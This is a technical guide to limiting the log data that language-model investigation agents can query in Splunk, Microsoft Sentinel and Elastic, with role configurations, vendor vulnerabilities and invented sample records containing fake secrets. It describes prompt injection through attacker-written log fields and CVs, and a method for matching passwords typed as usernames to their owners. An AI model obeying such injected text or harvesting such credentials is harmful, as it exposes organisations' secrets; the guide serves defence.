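# Limiting what language-model agents can read in Splunk, Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic

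## What a SIEM is and how a language-model agent queries it

A security information and event management platform, or SIEM, is software that collects an organisation's logs in one place for searching and alerting. Logs are records of events on computers, identity systems and applications, such as who signed in, which program started and which address a machine contacted. Splunk, Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic are three of the best-known SIEMs, and their vendors now let language models search those logs.

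Without a SIEM, an investigator has to log into each machine and copy its logs by hand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists avoiding this as one of the main benefits of a SIEM. The other main benefit is detection. A SIEM compares incoming logs with a set of rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something departs from them. Someone then has to find out whether the alert matters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that security teams tend to collect too much, and that the resulting false alarms can tire staff until they miss a real one. An investigation agent is a language model that takes over part of the work of investigating alerts by writing and running its own log queries.

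### From log line to record

A Windows computer logs event 4625 when a logon fails. Microsoft Entra ID, which checks sign-ins to many organisations' cloud applications, logs each attempt. A web server logs each request with the visitor's address, the time and the page. Forwarding software, or a connector to a cloud service, sends these records to the SIEM.

Splunk calls the sending program a forwarder and the receiving one an indexer. The indexer sorts incoming data by type, splits it into single events, finds each event's timestamp and writes the events to an index on disk. Splunk extracts many fields from the raw text only when somebody runs a search, so a query can extract fields that nobody defined beforehand. *Failed Login Query*, a post by Mmilaham on Splunk's user forum, describes an account-name field that sometimes contained only a dash. Mmilaham's second attempt used a text pattern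 to extract the name from the raw event instead.

Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch, stores each log entry as a JSON document, a list of named values. It normally keeps the original document in a field called `_source`, though some storage modes rebuild it on request. For logs, Elastic recommends a data stream, which spreads the documents over a rolling series of indices but can be searched as if it were one index. Sentinel is more like a conventional database. It stores logs in a workspace divided into tables, each with its own columns.

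The three vendors use different words for much the same structure:

| General term | Splunk | Microsoft Sentinel | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store: the named collection that holds records | index | workspace, and the tables inside it | index or data stream |
| Record: one logged event | event | row | document |
| Field: one named value inside a record | field | column | field |

### One question in three query languages

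Splunk uses SPL (Search Processing Language), Sentinel uses KQL (Kusto Query Language) and Elastic uses ES|QL (Elasticsearch Query Language). A query in each language is a pipeline. The first part specifies a data store, and each command after a vertical bar filters or reshapes the results so far.

Suppose an alert concerns a user called jsmith, and the investigator wants to count that user's failed sign-ins over the past 24 hours and see where they came from. In SPL:

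```
index=wineventlog EventCode=4625 TargetUserName=jsmith earliest=-24h
| stats count by IpAddress
```

The first line retrieves events from the `wineventlog` index that have the failed-logon code, the right user name and a time within the last 24 hours. In SPL, these conditions are joined by an implicit "and". The second line counts the events for each network address. The field names come from Splunk's *Detection* page for one machine failing to log on as many different users. Other ways of loading Windows logs into Splunk produce different names.

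In KQL:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(24h)
| where UserPrincipalName == "jsmith@contoso.com"
| where ResultType != "0"
| summarize Failures = count() by IPAddress
```

`SigninLogs` is the table of Entra ID sign-ins, so this query covers cloud accounts rather than the Windows machines in the SPL query. The three `where` lines set the period, the user and the outcome. Microsoft stores the outcome as a text code, in which 0 means success and anything else means failure. The last line counts the matching sign-ins by address. The examples in Microsoft's *Queries for the SigninLogs table* use the same few parts.

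In ES|QL:

```
FROM windows-security-logs
| WHERE @timestamp > NOW() - 24 hours
| WHERE event.code == "4625" AND user.name == "jsmith"
| STATS failures = COUNT(*) BY source.ip
| LIMIT 100
```

`FROM` names the index, the two `WHERE` lines filter first by time and then by event code and user, `STATS` counts, and `LIMIT` caps the number of rows returned.

These queries return only a list of addresses with a number beside each, but that limit comes entirely from how the queries are written. Without the `summarize` line, the KQL version would return every column of every matching row to the same identity with the same permissions. `SigninLogs` has more than ninety columns, including the user's location, device and session identifier, and the query above needed four.

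A count of failed logons is rarely enough to resolve an alert, either. The ES|QL example takes its index name from Elastic's *Tutorial* on threat hunting, which supplies sample records of a simulated attack whose victims include jsmith. The query finds one failure in those records, at 08:15, from the address 10.1.1.100. Two minutes later, a logon from the same address succeeds. This could be a mistyped password. But at 08:20 Microsoft Word on jsmith's workstation starts PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, with an encoded command, and at 08:25 the workstation connects to an outside address that the tutorial's threat list links to a known hacking group. The PowerShell record is in a second index and the connection record is in a third, so an investigator who could read only the sign-in index would probably have closed the case.

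### How an agent runs an investigation

A language model only produces text, so it needs a way to turn that text into a search. This is usually an MCP server, a service that offers a platform's functions to language-model agents as callable tools, using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, such as a KQL query. The application running the model passes the call to the server, which executes it. The application then adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step.

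The tools are similar across vendors. Sentinel has `search_tables` for finding relevant tables and `query_lake` for running KQL on its data lake, which stores logs long term. Splunk's *MCP Server tools* lists `find_data_source`, which takes a plain-language question and returns a ranked shortlist of places to search, and `splunk_run_query`. Elastic has `generate_esql` to write a query and `execute_esql` to run one.

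Microsoft documents one run of its tools from start to finish. The user worked in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, and asked for the three users most at risk and the reasons. An alert can start the same process, with the text of the alert in place of the question. The run went as follows:

1. The agent turned the question into keywords and searched for tables. It found four: two of sign-ins, one of risk detections from Entra ID and one of behaviour analytics.
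2. It searched again with broader terms, in case other tables were relevant.
3. It wrote a KQL query and ran it. The query failed with a semantic error, the sort of mistake that a wrong column name produces.
4. It corrected the query without help, and this time retrieved the risky users.
5. It ran one more query for details about those users.
6. It wrote an answer for the person who had asked.

Microsoft picked this run to show off its product, so it is no guide to how often agents succeed, but it does illustrate why nobody can list in advance which records an agent will read. The person who asked the question named no table and wrote no query, and the agent widened its search before it had read any log records. Both are reasonable ways to investigate.

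### Why permissions set the limit

A SIEM receives a query and an identity, and it runs the query if the identity has permission. An administrator might instruct the agent to query only the sign-in tables, and the model will probably comply most of the time. But the SIEM never receives that instruction, so it can't enforce the limit.

Exposure therefore depends on the agent's read scope, meaning everything its identity can retrieve from the SIEM by any query, including queries it has never run. Administrators set the read scope mostly through roles, which are named sets of permissions that they assign to people or programs. This method is called role-based access control (RBAC). The agent often has no role of its own. Splunk's tools run as the user who called them, so an agent working for an analyst sees exactly what the analyst sees, as Radidiya explains in *Splunk MCP Server 2.0*. Elastic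 also runs its agent tools as the current user. This saves administrators from maintaining a second set of permissions, but it also means that when a senior analyst who can search every index asks about one user's failed logons, the agent can search every index too.

An agent can depart from its instructions by accident, for instance when a narrow query returns nothing and it tries a wider one. Someone can also cause this deliberately through prompt injection, which is text placed in data that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Logs can also carry injected instructions, because outsiders write part of them. For example,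 one column in `SigninLogs` holds the user agent, the text a browser uses to describe itself. Whoever sends the request can set that text to anything, and an agent investigating a failed sign-in may well read it.

An older name for this kind of weakness is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they predict the next piece of text from all the text before it and have no built-in division between instructions and data. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and relying on safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. A SIEM's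 permission check is one such safeguard. For a tool that runs queries, the worst case is that the attacker can use it to retrieve anything in the read scope, though getting the data out of the organisation takes a further step.

David C also cites a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule suits an assistant that reads email from strangers. Applied literally to a SIEM, it would stop an investigation at the first record containing an attacker's text, because the attacker has no right to read the logs. Investigations exist to examine such records, so the agent has to keep some access after reading them.

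Elastic tells administrators to limit access to the data that the user or client needs. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the agent works out what it needs as it investigates. If the agent's read scope is too wide, a single query from a misled agent can reach records unrelated to the alert, including any passwords or access tokens that ended up in them. A scope that is too narrow can cause harm even without an attacker. Sentinel's table search covers only the tables that the user has access to, so an agent without access to the process logs might never learn that they exist, and could attribute jsmith's activity that morning to a mistyped password.

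## Why security logs contain passwords, tokens and personal data

A secret is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a session token or an API key. Secrets usually get into logs by accident, when a log line copies something larger that contains one, such as a command, a web address or an error report. Reyes (2024), in *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, points out that more people can typically read a company's logs than its databases, so a password that the database encrypts may be in plain text where more people can read it.

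### Command lines

When a program starts, Windows can log event 4688, which names the program and the user who started it. A separate setting, off by default, adds the full command line, including everything after the program's name. Turner's *Command line process auditing* gives the example of `wscript.exe`, a Windows program that runs scripts. The record shows that `wscript.exe` started, but it shows which script ran only if the setting is on.

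Investigators want that extra text. In the jsmith case, PowerShell starting on a workstation would have been unremarkable without the encoded command that followed its name. Hundreds of Splunk's ready-made detections use the command-line field, according to Splunk's *Enabling Windows event log process command line logging via group policy object*. Elastic's *Audit Process Creation And Command Line* lists the setting as a requirement for detections built on Windows process events.

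Many command-line tools also accept a password as part of the command, and Windows records that too. In its description of the setting that turns on this recording, which Turner reproduces, Microsoft warns that the text goes into the security log unencrypted and that anyone who can read security events can read it. Sysmon, a more detailed Windows monitoring service, has the same problem because its event 1 includes the command lines of both the new program and the program that started it. SpecterOps, a security company, documents a tool that searches these events for passwords, API keys and database credentials, and recommends it to both defenders and red teams (testers who play the role of attackers).

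Microsoft now recommends recording command lines anyway. On 30 September 2025, Munck (2025) announced in *Windows 11, version 25H2 security baseline* that Microsoft had enabled the setting that records them in its baseline, a package of recommended security settings for organisations. Munck's reason was that command lines expose attacks that otherwise look legitimate, such as the abuse of scripting tools already on the machine, with little effect on performance. Neowin's *Windows Server 2025 security baseline to get more frequent updates, streamlines settings* reported that Microsoft had made the same change for Windows Server 2025 earlier that year, on both domain controllers and ordinary servers. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 26H2 security baseline* lists no change to the setting, so the recommendation still applies.

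In the comments under Munck's post, a commenter, Amarjeet5, urged caution wherever staff or scripts put passwords in commands, because an event log keeps the password much longer than the computer's memory does. Aaron Margosis of the security company Tanium replied that Microsoft had previously made no recommendation for exactly this reason. Margosis wrote that passwords end up in command lines "far too often", though the restrictive default permissions on the Windows security log reduce the danger somewhat.

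Those permissions protect only the copy on the Windows machine. Once a forwarder sends the event to a SIEM, the SIEM's permissions control who can read it. Amarjeet5 and Margosis also discussed a Windows feature that encrypts sensitive event data, but Amarjeet5 had found the key management too burdensome and Margosis couldn't find out which parts of Windows use it. Encryption would also hide the command line from the detections that use it, unless the SIEM could decrypt it.

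Microsoft's recommendation is probably still right, because investigators lose so much without command lines. But an organisation that follows it should assume that its process logs contain working passwords.

### Passwords in the user-name box

People sometimes type their password into the user name field. The sign-in fails, and the sign-in service logs the failed attempt with the password recorded as the user name. Mitiga's *How Okta Passwords Can Be Compromised* (2023) describes this in the logs of Okta, a widely used sign-in service. *My Username Fields Have Passwords in Them! What Do I Do?*, by Brodsky and Bjerkeland, adds that it can happen with any sign-in provider.

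A password without a name attached might seem harmless, but the name is usually easy to find. Most people notice the mistake and sign in correctly soon afterwards. Mitiga, a security company, wrote a query that did the matching in three steps:

1. It found failed sign-ins whose user name looked like a password, with at least one capital letter, one small letter, one digit and one symbol.
2. It found successful sign-ins.
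3. It paired the two where the date, hour, device fingerprint, network address and browser description all matched.

Using this method, Mitiga found hundreds of potentially exposed credentials among its customers, some belonging to administrators. It didn't report how many customers, sign-ins or users there were, so readers can't calculate a rate. The pattern would miss passwords without a symbol, and some matches may have been unusual usernames.

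Okta responded that the behaviour is expected and that only Okta administrators can read its logs. Mitiga answered that customers often forward those logs to a SIEM, where people who are not Okta administrators can read them. Mitiga's argument is stronger, and it applies equally to an agent that searches the SIEM. The provider can prevent the problem at the source. Reyes notes that Amazon Web Services replaces the user name in some of its sign-in records with a notice that it has hidden the value for security reasons.

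### Web addresses, error reports and debug output

Some websites let users sign in by clicking an emailed link. The link's address contains a token that signs in whoever opens it. Reyes gives the example of a program that handles such links correctly and never logs them. The web server in front of it still logs the address of every page visitors request, so the token ends up in the logs even though neither component has an obvious bug.

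Secrets can enter logs through debug output, the extra detail that programs write when a developer is looking for a fault. Sometimes a developer adds a line that logs a session cookie for testing and forgets to remove it. Changing a setting can also expose secrets. Reyes describes a team that had built its production system to log only warnings and errors, until someone switched on debug messages and new secrets appeared in the logs.

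A flaw in Composer, a tool that installs PHP packages, could expose GitHub access tokens in debug output. Developers can put a token in the address from which Composer fetches a package, and Composer could print that address, including the token, when run with its most detailed debug output. CIRCL's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File*, a list kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates the disclosure to July 2026 and gives 2.2.29 and 2.10.2 as the fixed versions.

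Errors can also put secrets in logs, even when debug logging is off. When a request to another service fails, many programming libraries produce an error object that contains the full request and response, including any credentials. A developer can log that object with one line of code and never see what it contains. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, another vulnerability listing, describes such a flaw in Valtimo, an open-source platform for automating business processes. When an outside service returned an error, Valtimo wrote the request and response to its log at the "error" level, whatever the debug setting.

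In one case from 2025, the diagnostic logs of Docker Desktop, a program developers use to run applications in isolated containers, recorded the computer's environment variables. These are named settings that programs read when they start, and they often include API keys and passwords. Using auto-completion in a command window could trigger the logging. Docker stopped logging the variables in version 4.43.0, according to GCVE.

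### Splunk's MCP server logged its users' tokens

Splunk's MCP server connects language-model agents to Splunk. In April 2026, it was found to have been writing users' session and authorization tokens in clear text to `_internal`, the index where Splunk keeps logs about its own operation. A session token stands in for a password after sign-in, so anyone who copies a valid one may be able to act as the user it belongs to.

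Splunk (2026) disclosed the flaw on 15 April as CVE-2026-20205, a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The main facts are these:

| | CVE-2026-20205 |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Splunk MCP Server app below 1.0.3 |
| Who could read the tokens | anyone whose role could search `_internal`, or who held the `mcp_tool_admin` capability |
| Severity | 7.2 out of 10, "High" |
| Fix | upgrade to version 1.0.3 or later; no workaround |
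| Found by | Charlie Huggard, of Splunk |

Splunk rated the potential damage as high in every category, but the overall score would have been higher if the tokens had been easier to reach. Splunk noted that an attacker would need either the log files or administrative access to internal indexes, which only the admin role has by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-20205 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, included no independent score.

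The admin requirement protects less than it seems to when an administrator uses an agent, because the agent searches with its user's permissions. An administrator who asked an agent why the MCP server was malfunctioning would have been asking it to search `_internal`, and the results could have put other users' tokens into the text the model was reading. Splunk's advice to let only administrator-level roles read internal indexes does not cover this case.

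Splunk's *MCP Server release notes* date version 1.0.5 to 26 March, so customers who kept the app up to date had the fix before they heard of the flaw. But upgrading the app does not normally delete events that Splunk has already indexed, so old tokens could remain searchable until the events' retention period ends. Those tokens could still work if they had not expired and nobody had revoked them. The advisory has no instruction to revoke them.

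In February 2026, Splunk disclosed three flaws that exposed credentials in `_internal` on clustered installations. It told customers to replace their keys for Duo, a two-factor sign-in service, and gave similar advice for an RSA access key and for secrets used in single sign-on. In May, it disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-20239, with a severity score of 7.5. When a network connection failed, Splunk Enterprise discarded the data it had been handling and logged its full contents, including session cookies and response bodies, as a warning. None of these advisories mentions an attack, but they suggest that an index of seemingly routine operational data can be among the most dangerous for an agent to read.

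### How often logs contain secrets

There seems to be no good public figure for the proportion of SIEM records that contain a secret. Because production logs are sensitive, organisations rarely share them, so researchers have measured other things.

The most direct measurement is of personal data in the logs of Android apps. In *Is Your Private Information Logged?*, Chen, Deo and colleagues (2026) set up a test phone with a known name, email address and set of device identifiers. They ran popular apps while a program tapped and swiped at random, then searched the logs for exact copies of the known values and for their hashes under two common hash functions.

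| | Older app versions | Newer app versions |
|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | 83 | 78 |
| Apps that logged personal data | 35 (42%) | 51 (65%) |
| Log lines | 667,702 | 8,671,009 |
| Instances found | 610 | 651 |
| Instances that were only the phone's maker or model | 330 | 562 |

An alarming share of apps logged personal data, but few log lines contained it, roughly one instance per 1,100 lines in the older versions and one per 13,000 in the newer ones. Most instances were also trivial, such as a record that someone owns a Motorola phone, which doesn't identify the person. Between the older and newer versions, logged names rose from 3 instances to 82, while email addresses fell from 94 to 7. The apps were tested by random tapping, which reaches only part of an app, so the true numbers could be higher. The search did not cover passwords, and a company's servers and sign-in systems may behave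 quite differently from phone apps.

The closest figures on secrets come from software that could leak them. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend a language-model agent, drawn at random from a marketplace of 170,226. They searched the code and descriptions for signs of leaks, then ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They found credential leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness rather than malice, 1,007 were print or logging statements. These statements matter more in an agent than in most programs because agent software often passes whatever a skill prints to the model.

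Two other counts show that the problem is common, but they don't measure how common. CIRCL's list had 1,865 known vulnerabilities of the type "sensitive information in a log file" in September 2026, but one flaw might affect a million installations or none. Yuan, Wang and colleagues collected 101 reports of insecure logging code from 63 software projects for *Towards Secure Logging* (2026). They selected the reports because they concerned security, so the number can't be turned into a rate.

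Even a very low rate of secrets in logs would matter in a SIEM. If one record in a million contained a secret, a SIEM that took in 100 million records a day would gain 100 secrets daily, and a single text search could find many of them. Secrets also stay useful for longer than they should. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, by the security company GitGuardian, reports that 64% of valid secrets from 2022 had not been revoked by 2026. That figure is for secrets leaked mainly through code, but if secrets in logs last even roughly as long, an agent searching last year's records could still find working ones.

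An organisation can measure its own exposure with a Splunk search that Brodsky and Bjerkeland published. The search looks for user names of ten or more characters that resemble passwords, then uses the device fingerprint to find their likely owners. The results are also sensitive, because they list possible passwords next to people's names.

### Personal data is different

Personal data is harder to define than a secret. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) found no clear agreement on which parts of a log count as sensitive. *SDLog* (2025), which describes a system for detecting sensitive information in logs, uses a broad list that includes user names, network addresses, host names, file paths, web addresses and port numbers. Some of these can identify a person only when combined with other data. A port number is rarely personal, but a host name and a sign-in time together may point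 to one employee.

Investigators search for the kinds of data on that list. Without user names and network addresses, there would have been nothing to investigate in the jsmith case, and an unusual location is often the only reason for an alert. An agent that may not read any personal data can't do much of the job, but it can often do without the personal data of people unconnected with the alert.

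Investigators rarely need the value of a secret. They need to know that a password appeared in a command, whose it was and when, so that someone can change it. A token can be a partial exception, because an investigator may want to find every record that contains it. If the organisation [masks secrets on arrival](#) by replacing each token with a consistent substitute, searching for the substitute works just as well.

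Sensitive data and the evidence analysts need often share a field. A command line that reveals an attack may also contain a password, and the user-name field that identifies a person in one record may hold that person's password in the next.

### Four invented records

The following four records are invented, as are the people, systems and secrets in them. Later sections use these records to test each restriction. The field names are simplified because each SIEM has its own.

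```
R1  store: process logs
    time=08:52:10  host=FS-02  user=dpatel  program=net.exe
    command_line="net use \\FS-03\backup Copper-Lantern-58 /user:svc_backup"

R2  store: sign-in logs
    time=09:03:41  result=failure  user_name="Tq7!maple-Road"
    address=203.0.113.24  location="Leeds, UK"  device=a41c

R3  store: application logs
    time=09:05:17  service=orders  level=warning
    message="request failed: GET /v1/orders?access_token=INVENTED-9d27e6 status=502"

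R4  store: sign-in logs
    time=09:04:05  result=success  user_name=mkeller@example.com
    name="Maria Keller"  address=203.0.113.24  location="Leeds, UK"  device=a41c
```

In R1, an employee connected a server to a shared backup folder with a command that included the backup account's password. In R2, someone typed a password into the user-name box. R3 is a failed request that an application logged together with its web address, which contains a token that still works. R4 is an ordinary successful sign-in.

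| Record | Secret | What an investigator would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | password of `svc_backup` | the user, the host, the program and the rest of the command |
| R2 | a user's password | the time, result, address, location and device |
| R3 | a live access token | the service, the time, the error and the page requested |
| R4 | none | nearly all of it, if the alert concerns Maria Keller |

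R2 and R4 have the same address and device and are 24 seconds apart, so anyone who can read both can work out that the password in R2 is probably Maria Keller's. Both records are in the same store, and an agent investigating a sign-in has to read records like R4.

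## Limiting the agent to particular indexes, workspaces or tables

The bluntest way to keep a record from an agent is to deny it access to the whole store that holds the record. An identity's store-level scope is the set of indexes, workspaces, tables or data streams that it can search. The identity can read every record and field in that set, and nothing outside it. The SIEM checks only the name of the store, so the restriction holds however the agent words its query, even if nobody knew that the store contained passwords.

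The settings are easiest to follow for an identity that has only one role. A second, broader role can undo most of them.

### Splunk: lists of indexes

A Splunk role has a setting, `srchIndexesAllowed`, that lists the indexes its holders may search. A role for an agent that handles sign-in alerts might look like this:

```
[role_signin_agent]
search = enabled
srchIndexesAllowed = signin;orders_app
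srchIndexesDefault = signin
```

The `search` line lets the role run searches, and a working agent would need a few more capabilities like it. The third line restricts which indexes the role can search. The last line sets the index that Splunk searches when a query doesn't name one, and doesn't restrict access.

The list can contain wildcards, so `signin_*` covers every index whose name begins with `signin_`. According to Splunk's *authorize.conf*, the reference page for role settings, a lone `*` matches only ordinary indexes. Splunk's internal indexes, whose names begin with an underscore, need the separate pattern `_*`. A role with only `*` could not have read the session tokens that Splunk's MCP server wrote to `_internal`, but it could have read every process log and sign-in log in the company.

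A second setting, `srchIndexesDisallowed`, lists indexes that the role may not search, and it takes precedence over the first. For example, an administrator can allow `*` and disallow `payroll`. This seems to conflict with Splunk's *About configuring role-based user access*, which says that roles "never take access away". According to a reply in the forum thread *Restricting index access with srchIndexesDisallowed overwrites other group permissions*, the disallow entry applies even when another of the user's roles allows the index. If somebody later changes the role's indexes in Splunk's web interface, any wildcards in the disallowed list disappear, so they can unintentionally remove the protection provided by a pattern such as `hr_*`.

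For an agent, a list of allowed indexes is usually better than a list of excluded ones. When a team creates a new index, a role that allows everything except `payroll` can read it immediately, while a role with a short allowed list can't read it until an administrator adds it. Either result can be a mistake, but adding a missing index takes one line, whereas if the agent has already read a password in the new index, that password has to be changed everywhere it works.

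A role with a short list of allowed indexes can still inherit access to others. Splunk warns in its advice on securing indexes that its predefined `user` role can search all non-internal indexes by default. Administrators often import that role into new ones to get its basic capabilities, and the new roles inherit its index access too. The inherited indexes appear selected and greyed out in the web interface, and Splunk gives no way to deselect them.

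myli12, in *multiple indexes role-based access control*, described what looks like exactly this problem on Splunk's forum. myli12 had created a viewer role whose only allowed index was `c5only`. The summary page showed only data from that index, so the restriction seemed to work. But when a user with the role searched for `index="r2only"`, Splunk returned everything in that index too. The role imported `user`, which almost certainly explains it. Human users might never have typed the other index's name, but an agent looking for more evidence could easily try it.

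An administrator can check which indexes the agent can search by signing in as the agent and searching `index=*` and then `index=_*`, since Splunk returns results only from indexes the agent may search. After changing a role, the administrator should restart Splunk or reload its authentication settings before testing, because Splunk doesn't enforce the change until then.

An administrator can grant a Splunk role access to an index, but can't grant or deny it access to a source type, the label for an event's format, such as a Windows security log or a web server log. Splunk says that administrators need to secure the entire index instead. A role can have a search filter that mentions source types, but Splunk warns that users can get round such filters. If two source types need different readers, they have to be in separate indexes.

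### Sentinel: from workspaces to tables

Sentinel keeps its logs in a workspace in Log Analytics, a log database in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sentinel's built-in Reader, Responder and Contributor roles all grant read access to the workspace's data, and differ in what their holders can change. Microsoft recommends the Contributor role for service principals (identities that belong to programs) that perform automated management tasks. An administrator might reasonably follow the same recommendation when setting up an agent. The agent could then read every table in the workspace. It could also install software packages and edit detection rules, which an investigation doesn't require.

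Anything narrower takes extra work. Microsoft's *Manage table-level access in a Log Analytics workspace* describes three methods and recommends only granular RBAC:

| Method | What the administrator sets up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Granular RBAC | one role, assigned with a condition that names the tables | a faulty condition can lock out everyone it applies to |
| Dual role | one role that can run queries but read no data, and a Reader role on each permitted table | several assignments for each user or group |
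| Legacy actions | one custom role that lists the tables among its permissions | can't grant access to a single custom table |

The legacy method is the easiest to read. This part of a role definition grants access to the table of Entra ID sign-ins:

```
"Actions": [
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/read",
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/query/read",
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/query/SigninLogs/read"
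]
```

The first two permissions let the identity open the workspace and run queries, and the third lets it read `SigninLogs`. To allow every table but one, the administrator replaces the table's name with `*` and lists the exception under `NotActions`. Organisations often keep logs from their own applications in custom tables, but a legacy role can only grant access to all of these tables or none. If the log of the orders service (R3) were in a custom table, an agent that needed it could also read every other custom table.

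The dual role method uses the first two permissions but not the third. The administrator then assigns the Reader role in each table's access settings.

Granular RBAC separates the right to run a query from the right to read data:

```
"actions": [
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/read",
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/query/read"
],
"dataActions": [
  "Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/tables/data/read"
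]
```

On its own, this role can read every table. The restriction comes from a condition that the administrator adds when assigning the role:

```
(
 (
  !(ActionMatches{'Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/tables/data/read'})
 )
 OR
 (
  @Resource[Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/tables:name]
    StringEquals 'SigninLogs'
 )
)
```

The first half of the condition allows any request that doesn't try to read data, and the second half allows reads only from the `SigninLogs` table. Conditions can also test the values in a column, so they can filter individual rows. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in May 2025 and has since declared it ready for production. The built-in role Log Analytics Data Reader has the necessary permissions, so many administrators will only need to write the condition.

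The administrator should write the condition carefully. Microsoft's *Configure granular RBAC in Azure Monitor* notes that table names are case-sensitive, that a change can take 15 minutes to apply, and that a condition with a logic error gives every affected user an error message instead of results. It also says that if the organisation has turned on query auditing, the `LAQueryLogs` table shows whether a condition applied to each query. The administrator can therefore run a test query as the agent and look it up there.

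Custom tables may still cause problems. Their names end in `_CL`, but Microsoft's list of the characters allowed in a condition's values has only letters, digits and a few symbols, not including the underscore. The list could be incomplete, but nobody should rely on a condition for a custom table without testing it.

Table-level settings can also fail to limit what an agent reads. Azure's general Reader and Contributor roles override them, and several Entra ID roles, including Security Reader, grant read access to every workspace in Sentinel's data lake, where the `query_lake` tool runs its searches.

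### How access to a server can open its logs

A user can query a Log Analytics workspace in two ways. In workspace context, the query covers all the tables the user may read. In resource context, the user starts from an Azure resource, such as a virtual machine, and sees only that resource's logs. Microsoft built resource context for application teams, who can use it to read their own servers' logs without access to the security team's workspace.

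The workspace's access control mode determines which permissions Azure checks. Under "Require workspace permissions", the user needs permission for the workspace or the table, whether the query runs in workspace context or resource context. Under "Use resource or workspace permissions", Azure checks only the permissions on the resource when a query runs in resource context, and ignores those on the workspace. Microsoft confirms that Azure also ignores granular RBAC conditions in this case. Microsoft's *Manage access to Log Analytics workspaces* lists the second mode as the default for workspaces created since March 2019.

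Suppose an administrator limits an agent to `SigninLogs`, but a colleague has already given the agent's identity Azure's Reader role on the server FS-02 so that it can look up the server's configuration. If FS-02 is an Azure virtual machine, its process logs normally include its resource identifier. A query in resource context could then return R1, including the backup account's password, even though the agent's workspace permissions exclude that table. The same query would not return R2 or R4, because Entra ID sign-ins don't come from an Azure resource and lack a resource identifier unless the organisation adds one.

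Even if the agent's usual tools never send a query in resource context, the agent can still read logs that way, and so could anyone who stole its credentials. Setting every relevant workspace to "Require workspace permissions" prevents this. Application teams who read their logs through their servers may lose access, so they will need table permissions before the change.

Microsoft uses similar names for two different features, which makes this harder to get right. On the older page, it calls permissions on single resources "granular Azure RBAC", which the "Require workspace permissions" mode doesn't allow. The newer feature, called granular RBAC, needs that mode to be safe. An administrator who confuses the two could switch to the mode that makes the newer feature's conditions useless.

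### Elastic: patterns of names

An Elastic role lists indices or data streams by name and the privileges it grants on them. An agent needs `read` to query data, and some of its tools need `view_index_metadata` to look up which fields exist. According to Elastic's *Role structure*, the names can contain wildcards or be regular expressions. These patterns don't match the indices where Elastic stores its own configuration unless an administrator sets a special flag, which Elastic strongly discourages.

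Elastic roles have no equivalent of Splunk's disallowed list, but an answer in *X-Pack Security*, a thread on Elastic's forum, shows how to exclude indexes with a regular expression. Adapted to exclude payroll logs, the pattern would be `/logs-@&~(logs-payroll-@)/`, which matches every name that begins with `logs-` except those that begin with `logs-payroll-`. A plain list of permitted names is safer, because the pattern is easy to get wrong and hard for the next administrator to read.

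Programs usually connect to Elastic with an API key, and the key can carry its own list of index privileges. Elastic's *Authenticate MCP clients with API keys* begins with a sample key that contains this entry:

```
"names": ["*"],
"privileges": ["read", "view_index_metadata"]
```

A key for an agent that investigates sign-ins could have this one instead:

```
"names": ["logs-signin-*"],
"privileges": ["read", "view_index_metadata"]
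```

Both keys grant the same privileges, and neither can change any data. But the agent with the first key can read every ordinary index that the key's owner can read, which is probably all of them if an administrator created the key. That could include the traces that Elastic collects from its own agents, because Elastic lets anyone with `read` on the trace data stream see everybody's traces. If those traces contain query results, one agent could read what another agent found for a colleague with wider access.

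Elastic doesn't recommend `*` for production. The same page later gives a production sample that covers `logs-*` and `metrics-*`, and advises allowing only the indices that the tools need. In a SIEM, that sample would normally still match all the stores that hold R1 to R4, because Elastic's convention is to begin the names of log data streams with `logs-`. A newer Elastic page on API keys uses `customer-*` and tells readers to put in their own patterns. This is a better approach because people often paste a sample and change it only if it fails, and a sample with `*` never fails for lack of access.

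Elastic warns that an API key without a list of permissions can do everything its owner could do when creating it, and recommends such keys only for development and trusted administrative work. Updating an existing key with an empty list has the same effect, so an administrator who deletes every entry to block an agent would instead give it all the owner's permissions.

Administrators need to limit an agent's indices even if they take away its search tools, because every agent in Elastic's Agent Builder can call Elasticsearch directly through a set of tools that they can't remove. Those calls depend on the same index privileges.

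### Testing store-level limits on the four records

R1 is in the process logs, R2 and R4 are in the sign-in logs, and R3 is in the application logs. The outcome is the same on all three platforms, provided that no broader role or resource permission gets in the way:

| Stores the agent may read | Records it can read | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| all three, as with `*` | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
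| sign-in and application logs | R2, R3, R4 | 2 |
| sign-in and process logs | R1, R2, R4 | 2 |
| sign-in logs only | R2, R4 | 1 |
| process logs only | R1 | 1 |
| application logs only | R3 | 1 |

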